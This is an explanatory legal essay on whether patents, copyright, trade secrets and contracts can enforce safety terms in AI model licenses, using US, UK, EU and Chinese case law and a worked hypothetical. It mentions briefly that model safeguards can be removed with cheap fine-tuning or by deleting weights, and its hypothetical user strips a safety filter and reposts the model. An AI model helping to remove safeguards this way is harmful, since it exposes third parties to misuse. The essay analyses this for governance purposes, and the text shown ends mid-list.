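# Intellectual Property Licensing as a Way to Enforce AI Safety Conditions

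## What a license is and how it can carry a safety condition

An intellectual property license is permission from the owner of a patent, copyright or trade secret to do something the owner could otherwise forbid. For example, a studio gets a license to film a novel, and a drug maker gets one to produce a compound that someone else patented. The licensor grants the permission, and the licensee receives it. Licenses usually come with terms, most of which concern money, territory or credit, but a licensor can also set terms about safety, and AI companies now routinely do. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that all the major developers of generative AI restrict what people may do with their models.

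These terms matter most for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine what it does, and in an open-weight release anyone can download them. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer cut off access and has only legal remedies.

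### What each right forbids

A license is worth only as much as the legal prohibition it lifts, so this section covers the prohibitions first. The rules below are US law.

A patent covers an invention, such as a process, a machine or a chemical composition. According to the US Patent and Trademark Office's (USPTO) overview *Patents*, the owner can stop everyone else from making, using, selling or importing the invention. The right lasts 20 years from the filing date, provided the owner pays maintenance fees, and applies only in US territory. It can apply even to someone who came up with the same invention independently, according to the USPTO's *Trade secrets* page. Under the U.S. Code's *Infringement of patent* section, anyone who does these things "without authority" infringes the patent, and a license gives that authority.

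Copyright covers original expression, including computer programs, from the moment an author fixes it in a lasting form. Only the owner may copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies to the public, or perform or display it publicly, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*. These rights bind strangers as well as customers. The rights last until 70 years after the author's death or, for work that employees do for an employer, until 95 years after publication or 120 years after creation, whichever comes first. Copyright doesn't cover methods or systems, and it requires a human author, so lawyers doubt that it covers model weights.

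A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The USPTO's *Intellectual Property Toolkit* lists theft, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and espionage as improper ways to acquire a secret. It is also unlawful for a person to use or disclose a secret if they know, or have reason to know, that someone acquired it improperly. Working the secret out independently is lawful, and so is reverse engineering a legally obtained product. Owners can license their secrets, usually in return for a promise of confidentiality. The USPTO's *Trade secret policy* gives no time limit for protection, but protection ends permanently once the information is no longer secret. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download therefore gives up trade secret protection in them, though not in the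 training methods it keeps secret.

A contract forbids only what a party has agreed not to do, for as long as the agreement runs. In *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced the license on a telephone-directory database against a buyer who had to accept it on screen before the software would run. It did so even though the listings themselves were probably too unoriginal for copyright. A contract can therefore cover material that no intellectual property right protects, but it binds fewer people. The court observed that someone who found a copy of the database on the street would owe nothing under the license, because contracts "generally affect only their parties", while copyright is "a right against the world". Henderson and Lemley report that courts in some jurisdictions reject a contract term that forbids copying what copyright law leaves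 free, on the theory that federal law displaces, or preempts, the state-law claim.

### Private licenses and government permits

The word "license" can also mean a government permit, such as a driver's license or a license to run a nuclear reactor. A permit lifts a ban that the state has imposed on everyone, whereas an intellectual property license lifts a ban that one owner controls. Having one does not replace the need for the other. A patent does not even entitle its owner to use the invention, so a company with a patent on a drug still needs the regulator's approval to sell it. A developer that trains its own model without anyone else's protected material needs no intellectual property license, so no licensor can impose safety terms on it. This is a serious limit on the approach, which governs only people who want something the licensor owns.

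Private licensing can be combined with government oversight. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, discussed having the government review and approve a model's license before the developer releases the weights.

Private licensing is attractive because it is fast. A developer can write a term today and attach it to every download tomorrow, without waiting for a legislature. According to an article in The Conversation, open licenses with responsible-use terms have this advantage because software developers already understand licenses and can adopt them at scale with little effort. The article also notes that licenses are only as good as the ability to enforce them. Licensing also matters for technical reasons. Henderson and Lemley point out that no filter can reliably stop a model from writing a phishing email that looks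 exactly like an innocent one, so some misuse can only be addressed with legal tools.

Critics object that private companies end up making public rules. Henderson and Lemley want legislatures to separate good uses of AI from bad ones by "statutory provisions, not private fiat", and they worry that broad terms deter honest research and competition. For example, they cite the image-generation company Midjourney, whose terms threatened to pursue users who knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and cost the company money. Midjourney dropped the wording after complaints from researchers who were testing whether image models reproduce copyrighted material. Terms of this kind also often forbid customers to build competing models. Still, Henderson and Lemley admit to being "of two minds", because if courts strike the terms down, developers lose one of their few tools against misuse.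 The objection seems strongest against terms a company writes for its own commercial benefit and weaker against terms that repeat an existing legal prohibition, though those also add less.

### Conditions and covenants

The licensor's claim against a licensee who breaks a term depends on whether the term is a condition or a covenant. A condition is a term that the permission itself depends on, so a licensee who breaks it can be infringing the owner's right. A covenant is a promise, and breaking it gives the licensor only a claim for breach of contract.

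Copyright infringement has much heavier legal consequences than breach of contract, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). Contract damages are generally limited to the licensor's actual loss. A copyright owner can also claim the infringer's profits, or can choose statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work instead. The owner can seek injunctions, seizure of copies and legal fees, and can sue people downstream with whom it never had a contract. The difference in damages may matter most for safety terms, because a licensor may have lost no money when a licensee uses a model to hurt a third party.

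*MDY* concerned Glider, a program that played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft while its user was away. The game's publisher, Blizzard, banned such bots in its terms of use. Blizzard argued that a player who ran one exceeded the license, and so infringed copyright when the computer copied the game into memory. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected this argument. Nothing in the terms made the permission depend on obeying the ban, and under the state law that governed the contract, courts read ambiguous terms as covenants rather than conditions where possible.

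The court also gave a reason that applies well beyond games. Breaking a license term can amount to copyright infringement only if the conduct involves something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work, though the court left room for an exception for failure to pay. It borrowed an example from an earlier case, in which a licensee may make one copy of a book but must not read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would be infringement, but reading the last ten pages would only break a promise, because copyright law does not forbid reading. The court reasoned that without this limit, any software owner could turn conduct it disliked into infringement by labeling a ban on that conduct a condition of the license.

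Conditions can hold up even in a free license. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Robert Jacobsen had given away software for programming model trains under a license that let anyone modify and distribute it "provided that" they marked their changes and met certain other requirements. According to Jacobsen, a commercial rival used some of the files without the authors' names, the copyright notices or any account of what had changed. The trial court saw at most a breach of contract. The Federal Circuit vacated that decision. It reasoned that "provided that" typically creates a condition under California law, and that these conditions governed modification and distribution, which are rights of the copyright owner. AI companies also write conditions into their licenses. For example, Liquid AI's *LFM License* makes both its copyright and patent permissions depend on a limit on commercial use.

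### Three kinds of safety term

A use restriction forbids named uses. The best-known examples are Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, which let people use and share a model freely except for a list of banned purposes. The RAIL for the image generator Stable Diffusion bans giving medical advice, and OpenAI's usage policy bans developing or using weapons. Such restrictions often cover uses that technical safeguards don't block. Henderson and Lemley found that models still answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even when their providers' terms prohibited it.

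A safeguard duty requires the licensee to keep or add a protection. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires AI providers to put a hidden marker in generated content so that people can identify and trace it. Providers must also require licensees, by contract, to preserve the system's ability to add this marker.

Other terms require the licensee to follow a process. The Allen Institute for AI's *ImpACT License Low Risk* requires anyone who plans to release a modified version of a model to first tell the institute what that version is for. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy required a qualified professional to review advice in high-risk fields before it was shared. Duties to test a model before deployment or to report serious incidents afterward are also process terms. A licensor can fairly easily notice a missing pre-release report once the modified model is public, but a missing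 incident report is harder to notice because the licensor has to learn of the incident some other way.

### What must hold for a term to bind

Writing the term is the easy part. For it to bind anyone in practice, five things must hold at once:

1. The licensor has a valid right in the material, or a valid contract with the user.
2. The term is clear enough for a court to say what counts as a breach and what follows from one.
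3. The right or the contract reaches the person who actually does the forbidden thing.
4. Someone can detect the breach and connect it to that person.
5. The licensor has a remedy that stops the conduct or makes it costly, and is willing to use it.

Strength on one point does not make up for failure on another, and fixing one can weaken the next. A contract can substitute for a missing copyright, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. Enforcement also depends on how the developer distributes its model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor use and close accounts. In 2024, OpenAI closed the account of a developer whose chatbot imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. When the weights are open, misuse is difficult to detect and to remedy. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term,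 despite clear evidence of misuse.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer releases the weights of a capable model under a license with three terms: users may not use the model for weapons, must keep the safety filter that blocks dangerous requests, and must report serious incidents to the developer. One user downloads the model, removes the filter and reposts the modified model under a permissive license. Another user finds the repost and builds a product on it without seeing the original terms.

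None of this takes much skill or money. Henderson and Lemley cite experiments in which less than a dollar's worth of additional training removed the safeguards from a version of ChatGPT, and others in which deleting three percent of a model's weights was enough. The repost would also look normal, because permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache-2.0 dominate open-source AI, according to Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026). These licenses signal that anyone may use, change and share the material. They require users to pass on the license text, the copyright notice and the attribution, but those duties don't concern safety, so the second user has good reason to believe that the model comes with no safety terms.

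The first user has plainly broken the safeguard duty, so the developer has a claim for breach of contract if the download formed one. The second user is like the person who finds the database on the street. The contract does not bind them, but a copyright in the weights would, if one exists.

Even if the developer held a copyright in the model, it would not support all three terms equally. The first user altered the model and distributed it, and copyright reserves both acts to the owner, so a well-drafted condition about the filter could make the breach an infringement. Copyright probably doesn't reserve designing a weapon with the model or keeping quiet about an incident. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the terms covering those acts would remain promises even if the developer labeled them conditions, so they wouldn't bind the second user, who never promised anything. Copyright therefore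 does little to support the weapons ban, presumably the term the developer cares about most. A patent would support it better, because using an invention without permission is itself infringement.

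## Which rights a developer holds in an AI model

In the worked case, the developer can sue the first user for copyright infringement only if it owns a copyright in something that user copied, changed or shared. It might claim copyright in the weights, the model's outputs, the collection of training data or the code that runs the model. Henderson and Lemley examined all four and concluded that US copyright probably covers neither the weights nor the outputs, which are the parts users want. This gap in copyright protection also weakens the contract claim the developer would fall back on.

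### The argument against copyright in weights

The argument starts from the rule that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The US Copyright Office takes this to mean that a person must have controlled the creative choices and given the work its expressive form. In its 2023 guidance, the Office compared someone who prompts an AI system to a client who tells a commissioned artist what to depict but leaves the artist to decide how.

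Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the model's billions of weights, and nobody chooses their individual values. Their example is researchers who wanted models with particular political views. Developers typically make such a model by collecting texts that express the view and updating the weights until the model tends to express it too. That work is at least as remote from the finished product as writing a prompt is. Researchers can now edit some specific behaviors directly, but Henderson and Lemley note that training still produces most of what a model does.

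They also argue that weights are functional. Copyright doesn't cover methods, and weights are in effect a method for turning inputs into outputs, so weights might be unprotected even if a human had picked every number.

The best counterexample is object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer executes. Hardly anyone can read it and it exists to make a machine work, yet a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying it infringes copyright. People who download a model also copy a long file of numbers in full. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a compiler's translation of code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original.

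This reply works for authorship but not really for function, since object code is as functional as weights. The case against copyright in weights therefore rests mostly on the lack of an author. A developer could answer that it made many creative choices along the way, especially in safety training, where staff may write rules and sample answers by hand. But those are choices about how to produce the weights, and a copyright in the sample answers would cover their text, not the weights.

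No US court has decided the question. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found no settled precedent and considered protection unlikely. The nearest ruling concerns Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who tried to register an image that his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a work to have a human author "in the first instance" (Morgan Lewis, *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*, 2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). Thaler had named the machine as the author, so the case did not settle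 how much human involvement is enough. A developer would have a better claim than Thaler because it would name its engineers as the authors, but it would still face the commissioned-artist problem.

If Henderson and Lemley are right, the first user did not infringe any copyright in the weights by copying, altering and reposting them. Careful drafting of the license would not change that, because a license condition limits a permission, and the user didn't need one.

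### Other people's works inside the weights

The weights may still contain someone else's copyrighted material. Researchers have extracted long passages of some books from some models nearly word for word, so the weights must encode those passages in some form. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. The Copyright Office has gone further and treats anything contained in the weights as a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper find no support for that position in the case law. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) agrees with the Office, arguing that weights are stable files from which a machine can recreate protected works, and that an output filter does not change what the files contain. *We Should Separate Memorization from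 Copyright* (2026) argues, however, that reconstructing a text from a model does not necessarily prove that the model contains a copy.

European courts have split over whether a trained model can itself be a copy of works in its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, against OpenAI over song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the court held OpenAI responsible, rather than its users, because the company picks the training data, trains the models and controls what they memorize. That same month, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about an image generator, that a trained model is not itself a copy of the works used in training. ITLawCo explains that the court reached this conclusion because the weights encode statistical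 relationships and store no pictures.

These rulings decide who can sue the developer but give the developer no right of its own. If a model does contain a copy of a novel, anyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, and the infringement claim belongs to the novelist. The most secure copyright in a set of weights may therefore belong to someone with no interest in enforcing the developer's safety terms.

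A developer could try to exploit this by training a model to memorize a text the developer wrote, then licensing access to that text on safety conditions. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone would try it. The idea is technically dubious, and the developer would be conceding the point that authors are trying to prove against AI companies in court. The copyright would also cover only the planted text, which a user might be able to erase with further training.

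### Weights outside the United States

British law looks more favorable to developers. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it. A company that assembled the data, the computers and the engineers fits this description well. But the work must still be original, and it is unclear how that test applies to something no human composed. The government has also considered abolishing the provision, so it may not last.

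The European Union has a separate right in databases, which rewards investment and requires no creativity. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, asked whether this right could cover model weights, since no individual writes them and training takes a lot of computing time. Weights fit the right awkwardly because EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The Court of Justice also counts money spent on collecting existing data toward the required investment, but not money spent on creating new data, and training looks more like creation.

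China has produced the clearest ruling in a developer's favor. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, trained a model on drawings it had commissioned from artists and matching real-life images, so that it could turn users' photos and videos into animated characters. A rival app, B612, then launched a similar effect. On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared the two models and found their architecture and layer data highly identical. The rival offered no evidence of substantial differences, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). The court held that Douyin's investment had given it a competitive interest in the model's architecture and parameters, and that using them without permission violated the field's business ethics. It relied on unfair competition law and rejected protection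 under copyright law.

The ruling fits a company that copies a closed model into a competing product better than it fits the first user, who downloaded a model the developer had offered to everyone and may not compete with the developer. To reach that user, a Chinese court would have to decide that removing a safety filter is itself unfair competition, which goes well beyond the Douyin case.

### Outputs, training data and code

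Developers mostly don't claim to own outputs. OpenAI's terms assign the user all of OpenAI's rights in them, "if any". Anthropic's terms do the same, but only if the user complies with the terms. That condition probably gives Anthropic no way to punish misuse, since it likely has no right to withhold. The U.S. Copyright Office does not register material that a machine produced without creative input from a human, and it regards a prompt alone as too little. A user who edits or arranges the material can own that contribution. Chinese courts have been more generous to users. In *Li v. Liu*, a Beijing Internet Court case described in National Law Review, a man had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion by choosing the model, writing prompts and adjusting settings. The court recognized the copyright in the picture as his, so the developer had no right in it.

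The training data is no better a basis for claiming copyright in the model. A collection of facts or works can qualify for US copyright if someone selected or arranged the contents creatively, but collecting whatever is available on the internet doesn't meet that standard. Many developers start from the same public archive, Common Crawl, and filter it automatically. Deliberate filtering decisions might qualify for some protection, but the developer would still have to show that the model is substantially similar to the dataset, and a model's weights rarely resemble the text it was trained on.

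The code that loads and runs the weights is the part of a model that copyright most likely protects, but it is also the easiest to replace. Many programs can run the same weights, and if a developer designed weights to work only with its own software, others could reverse-engineer compatible software. The Supreme Court's decision in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), which allowed Google to reuse part of a programming interface, supports their right to do so. AI may also weaken the copyright in code, because AI agents now write a great deal of software without human review. A speaker at the April 2026 panel *Copyrightable Subject Matter and the Special Problem of Software* suggested that this might push developers toward trade secrecy and possibly patents.

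Whether copyright in the code restricts the first user depends on how the developer built the filter. If the filter is a separate program that checks the model's answers, the user can remove it by not running it, which copyright doesn't forbid. A condition in the code's license could apply if the user reposts the developer's code along with the weights, but the user can avoid this by posting the weights alone.

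### Trade secrets in a closed model

A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers has a much stronger position under trade secret law. The weights are valuable because competitors don't have them, and a trade secret doesn't need a human author. The same goes for the training recipe, the data mix and unpublished architectural details.

Trade secret law can support a use restriction in a way that copyright can't. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, misappropriation includes unauthorized use by someone who received the secret under a duty to limit its use. Suppose a developer gives its weights to a cloud company under a confidentiality agreement that permits only filtered access. If the cloud company runs the model without the filter, the developer could claim misappropriation as well as breach of contract. Patents aside, this may be the most useful right a developer has in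 its weights for enforcing safety terms.

Trade secret protection has gaps even for closed models. Federal law allows reverse engineering, and researchers have recovered the exact values of some layers of a commercial model by sending it queries. Developers forbid reverse engineering in their terms of use, but courts disagree about whether such bans are enforceable. Henderson and Lemley expect trouble for a developer that uses standard terms to prohibit what trade secret law deliberately permits.

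Publishing a model's weights ends their trade secret protection because they are no longer secret. A license that calls the weights confidential doesn't change this if anyone can accept its terms and download them. The developer has no trade secret claim against a user who downloads the weights from its public page with its consent, even if that user later breaks the license.

### How a user agrees to a license

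A developer with no intellectual property right in the weights needs an agreement to enforce its conditions. An ordinary open-source license can work without an agreement because copying the program without permission infringes the copyright, whereas copying unprotected weights is wrong only if the person promised not to.

US courts readily find that such promises were made. The Ninth Circuit distinguishes three designs. Courts enforce "clickwrap" agreements, in which the user clicks to accept the terms, but not "browsewrap" agreements, in which the terms are only posted somewhere on the site. A "sign-in wrap" tells users, near the button they press, that using the service means accepting the terms, and its enforceability falls in between. Courts mostly ask whether the user had reasonable notice, and they don't require proof that anyone read the terms. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative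 AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found terms attached to all 86 AI tools it sampled.

A download can work the same way. Meta and Stability AI require a click before anyone can download Llama or Stable Diffusion weights from the official pages. If the first user clicked, they almost certainly have a contract with the developer. A license file in the same folder as the weights is much weaker evidence of a contract, because a user can download everything without seeing the license.

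A hosted service's terms also may not cover every use of the service. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had collected public data from Facebook and Instagram. Meta's terms did not govern that collection because the company could reach the data without logging in. An AI company that lets people use a chatbot without an account could lose a contract claim for the same reason.

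### How copyright law can defeat the contract

Even if the first user did agree, that user can still argue that federal copyright law preempts the contract claim. Under express preemption, the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to a copyright owner's rights. Most courts ask whether the claim requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim.

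In *ProCD*, the telephone-directory case, the Seventh Circuit held that copyright law did not preempt a contract claim, because a contract binds only its parties. Many courts follow this approach, under which copyright law would almost never preempt a developer's license.

The Second Circuit rejected a contract claim over copied text in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius ran a website where music fans transcribed song lyrics. It accused Google of copying the transcriptions through an intermediary and showing them in search results, in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it couldn't sue for infringement and instead sued for breach of contract. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction and derivative use, which copyright already governs.

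Copyright law can block a claim over something copyright doesn't protect. Henderson and Lemley explain that the rule exists because Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and a company could otherwise undo that choice by reclaiming them through standard terms. In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding* (2004), however, the Eleventh Circuit held that ideas fall outside copyright's subject matter altogether and so escape preemption. Henderson and Lemley think that decision is wrong. If other courts followed it, a developer would benefit from arguing that its weights are purely functional, but the same argument hurts its copyright claim.

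A court can also find that a contract conflicts with the purposes of copyright law, even if the contract passes the extra-element test. Judge William Alsup did so in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). X, the social media company, had sued Bright Data for collecting public posts and selling them. X's users owned their posts, and X had only a non-exclusive license to them. Alsup concluded that X was trying to create a private copyright system for material it didn't own. In his view, enforcing X's terms would let it exclude people without an owner's right to do so, deprive them of fair use, and restrict material that Congress had left free. He was concerned with mass terms that bind hundreds of millions of users, which he distinguished from contracts negotiated between two sophisticated parties. His reasoning is therefore less likely to threaten a developer that signs individual agreements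 with its largest customers than one that posts a license for everybody.

Law professor Guy Rub welcomed the ruling in a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*. Rub thinks courts are right to ask whether a contract claim conflicts with copyright policy, and notes that this approach also lets them avoid a line of Ninth Circuit decisions that rejected express preemption of contract claims. The ruling could also affect open-source software. *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (2024) connects it to *SFC v. Vizio*, in which a nonprofit sued under contract law alone to make a television maker release source code. AI developers without a copyright would have to bring the same kind of claim.

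In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson of the same court reached a different result. Reddit had sued Anthropic in a California state court for collecting its users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. Thompson disagreed and sent the case back. According to Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026), she found that Reddit's ban on commercial scraping created obligations beyond those of copyright law. The ruling helps anyone who wants to enforce terms of use, but it decided only which court should hear the case. If Anthropic sued a user for breaching its own terms, the user could make the same argument Anthropic made here.

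### Why safety terms do better than bans on competing

Whether a term is preempted depends on what it forbids, and bans on competing are the most likely to be preempted. Many AI companies prohibit customers from training other models on their outputs. Henderson and Lemley consider this almost exactly the situation in *Genius*, because the company is using a contract to control the copying of text it doesn't own. Such bans also have every feature that troubled Alsup, since the company tells users that they own the outputs, restricts what they may do with them, and denies others the fair use defense it relies on for its own training.

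A ban on impersonating people or writing malicious code protects privacy or public safety and has little to do with copying, so a court can more easily find the extra element. Alsup himself accepted that state privacy laws should survive because they serve interests outside copyright. Henderson and Lemley think narrow safety terms could survive for similar reasons, though they warn that his approach might still defeat some of them. A term that is vague or disguises a commercial restriction would be at greater risk.

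Of the three terms in the worked case, the weapons ban is the least likely to be preempted, since it concerns what someone does with the model and serves an obvious public interest. The duty to report incidents should also survive in most courts, because it requires an act unrelated to copying. The filter duty is more likely to be preempted because it restricts how users may modify the model and share the result, and copyright reserves adaptation and distribution rights to owners. Henderson and Lemley place terms that restrict copying and modification among those most open to express preemption.

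This reverses the order under copyright, which would give the filter duty the most support. The developer's best argument is that the filter duty exists to prevent harm and leaves users free to copy and adapt everything else. That argument should succeed in a court that follows *ProCD*, but it is much less certain to succeed in the Second Circuit.

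## What patents could add

A patent could bind the second user in the worked case, who built a product on the reposted model, because patents apply even to people who never agreed to a contract or copied anything. The developer's contract does not bind that user, and copyright probably doesn't either.

Suppose the developer has patented a method that the model uses to compute answers whenever it runs. The second user then infringes each time the product answers a question, even if they don't know the patent exists. The permissive license on the repost is no defense, because the first user can't license rights that belong to the developer.

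Other developers' safety terms normally don't apply to a company that trains its own model from scratch, but a patent can still bind it. If the company can't train or run a competitive model without a patented technique, it needs the patent owner's permission.

Patent law, unlike copyright law, reserves every use to the owner, so the owner can license some uses and withhold others. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of license in *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938). A manufacturer had permission to make patented amplifiers for home radios but not for cinemas. It sold some to a company that supplied cinemas, and both companies knew the license didn't allow this. The Court held that both had infringed. A license that permits every use of a model except weapons work could operate the same way.

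Whether a patent binds the second user depends on its claims, the numbered sentences that define what it covers. A claim to a training method covers the training, so the second user, who only runs the finished model, wouldn't infringe it. To bind that user, the developer needs a claim to the way the model runs or to a computer system that runs it.

### Which AI inventions qualify

US patents don't cover abstract ideas, and courts count mathematics as abstract. This is a problem for machine learning patents. Since *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), courts have first asked whether a claim is about an abstract idea. If it is, they ask whether the claim adds an "inventive concept" that turns the idea into a patentable application.

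The Federal Circuit, which hears almost all US patent appeals, first applied this test to machine-learning patents in April 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*. Recentive had sued Fox over four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and choose which programs a broadcaster shows in each region. The court found the patents ineligible because they applied established methods to a new kind of data without improving the methods. Working faster than people did not make the software eligible. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

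In July 2026 the Federal Circuit applied the same reasoning in *Dental Monitoring v. Align*. The patents covered software that examines patients' photos to judge, for example, whether a dental aligner fits. One requirement was training the software on more than 1,000 labeled dental images, which the court considered a conventional part of machine learning. The patents also listed well-known neural networks that would work, which made it hard to argue that the network was new. The decision isn't binding precedent. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* concludes that an automation claim is most likely to survive if it describes a specific technical mechanism that changes how the computer performs the task.

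The patent office has meanwhile become more open to AI patents. The case that set its direction, *Ex parte Desjardins*, concerned a Google application for a way to train one model on a series of tasks without making it forget the earlier ones (Cooley, *Ex Parte Desjardins*, 2025). An internal appeal board had found the invention ineligible. In September 2025, a review panel under the office's new director, John Squires, reversed that finding. The panel agreed that the claim involved mathematics but reasoned that the method improved how the model itself works. The office made the decision precedential in November, and Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, told examiners how to apply it. The decision didn't get Google a patent, because the panel left a separate obviousness rejection in place (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Eyes on AI*). Courts also don't have to follow the patent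 office on eligibility.

*Recentive* and *Desjardins* are compatible, and together they suggest which safety inventions might qualify. A patent on using a standard classifier to block dangerous requests would resemble Recentive's, since it applies a familiar tool to new material. A new method for retraining a model without erasing its safety training would closely resemble Google's invention in *Desjardins*.

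### Ways around a patent

A specific patent claim is more likely to be valid but easier to avoid. Someone infringes a claim only by practicing every one of its elements or a close equivalent of each, so a competitor can often avoid infringement by changing one element.

Maling recounts in *Open and shut* how Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI then built its GPT models on it. Google obtained a US patent in 2019, but its main claim describes a network with both an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the output. GPT models have only a decoder, so that claim wouldn't cover them. Google later obtained a separate patent on decoder-only networks. An owner can fill gaps with further patents, but only if it thinks of the alternative early enough to claim it.

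Infringement can also be hard to detect. Anyone can work out an open-weight model's architecture from its files, but can learn much less from them about how the developer trained it. A closed developer can hide both. Maling notes that leaked trade secrets are hard to detect when the recipient runs a closed model, and the same is true of a patented training step. A patent owner needs some evidence before it can sue and make the other side hand over its records. The easiest patents to enforce are therefore those that cover a model's architecture or the way it runs, and the easiest people to sue are those who release or use open weights.

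A US patent also doesn't cover training abroad. In *NTP v. Research in Motion* (2005), the Federal Circuit held that using a method infringes a US method claim only if every step takes place in the United States. A patent owner can stop imports of products made abroad with a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the same court held that this rule covers only physical goods and not information, so it may not cover model weights. The owner can apply for patents in other countries, at extra cost in each one.

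Anyone in the world can read a patent. It has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the patent office normally publishes applications after 18 months. Publication is mostly an advantage for a safety technique, but if the technique makes models more capable, publication spreads knowledge that the owner hoped to control, including to countries where the owner has no patent.

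A patent's term is twenty years from the filing date, which is long by the standards of AI, but the delay before the owner can enforce it may matter more. The owner can't sue until the patent office grants the patent, which often takes two years or more, and by then developers may have moved on to another technique. If the technique is still essential when the patent expires, the owner can no longer use the patent to impose safety conditions.

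### When a sale ends the owner's control

An authorized sale ends the patent owner's control over the item sold. This rule, called patent exhaustion, limits the use of patents to enforce safety conditions on a product after it is sold.

Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed not to reuse them. Impression Products acquired the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that Lexmark could not sue for patent infringement, however clear its restriction was, and at most had a contract claim against its own customers.

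The rule also covers patents on methods. LG licensed Intel to make and sell chips that used LG's inventions, but wanted Intel's customers to know the license didn't cover combining the chips with other companies' parts. The computer maker Quanta combined them anyway. In *Quanta v. LG Electronics* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Intel's authorized sales had exhausted LG's patents, including its method patents, because the chips embodied the essential parts of the inventions.

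A developer might avoid exhaustion by licensing its model instead of selling it. In *Lexmark*, the Court accepted that a patent owner can restrict a licensee in ways it can't restrict a buyer. It also explained that when a licensee knowingly sells outside the license, as the amplifier manufacturer did, the sale is unauthorized and doesn't exhaust the patent. On this reasoning, if the first user reposted the model without its filter, the developer could bring a patent claim against the second user.

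It is less clear how a court would treat the developer's own public download page. The Federal Circuit held in *LifeScan v. Shasta* (2013) that giving a product away exhausts a patent just as selling it does. A court might decide that people who download a free model own their copies, whatever the developer calls the arrangement.

Even then, the developer could rely on *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013). Vernon Bowman, a farmer, bought soybeans from a grain elevator and planted them. Many carried Monsanto's patented resistance to a weedkiller, so Bowman sprayed the field with it and saved seed from the surviving plants for later crops. The Supreme Court held unanimously that exhaustion allowed Bowman to eat or resell the beans he bought, but not to grow new ones. By analogy, someone who owns a copy of a model could run it but couldn't make more copies to hand out. The Court left open whether the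 same rule applies when copying is a necessary but incidental step in using an item, a description that fits loading a model into a computer's memory well but doesn't fit posting it on a website.

### Why a court may award only money

Someone who licenses a patent for the sake of safety usually wants the unsafe use to stop, which requires an injunction. Before 2006, US courts granted one in over 90 percent of cases in which they found a valid patent infringed, according to Alston & Bird's *Renewed U.S. Interest in Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement* (2026). The Supreme Court ended that practice in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). The owner now has to show four things:

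1. It has suffered an injury that can't be repaired.
2. Money wouldn't be adequate compensation.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favors an injunction.
4. An injunction wouldn't harm the public interest.

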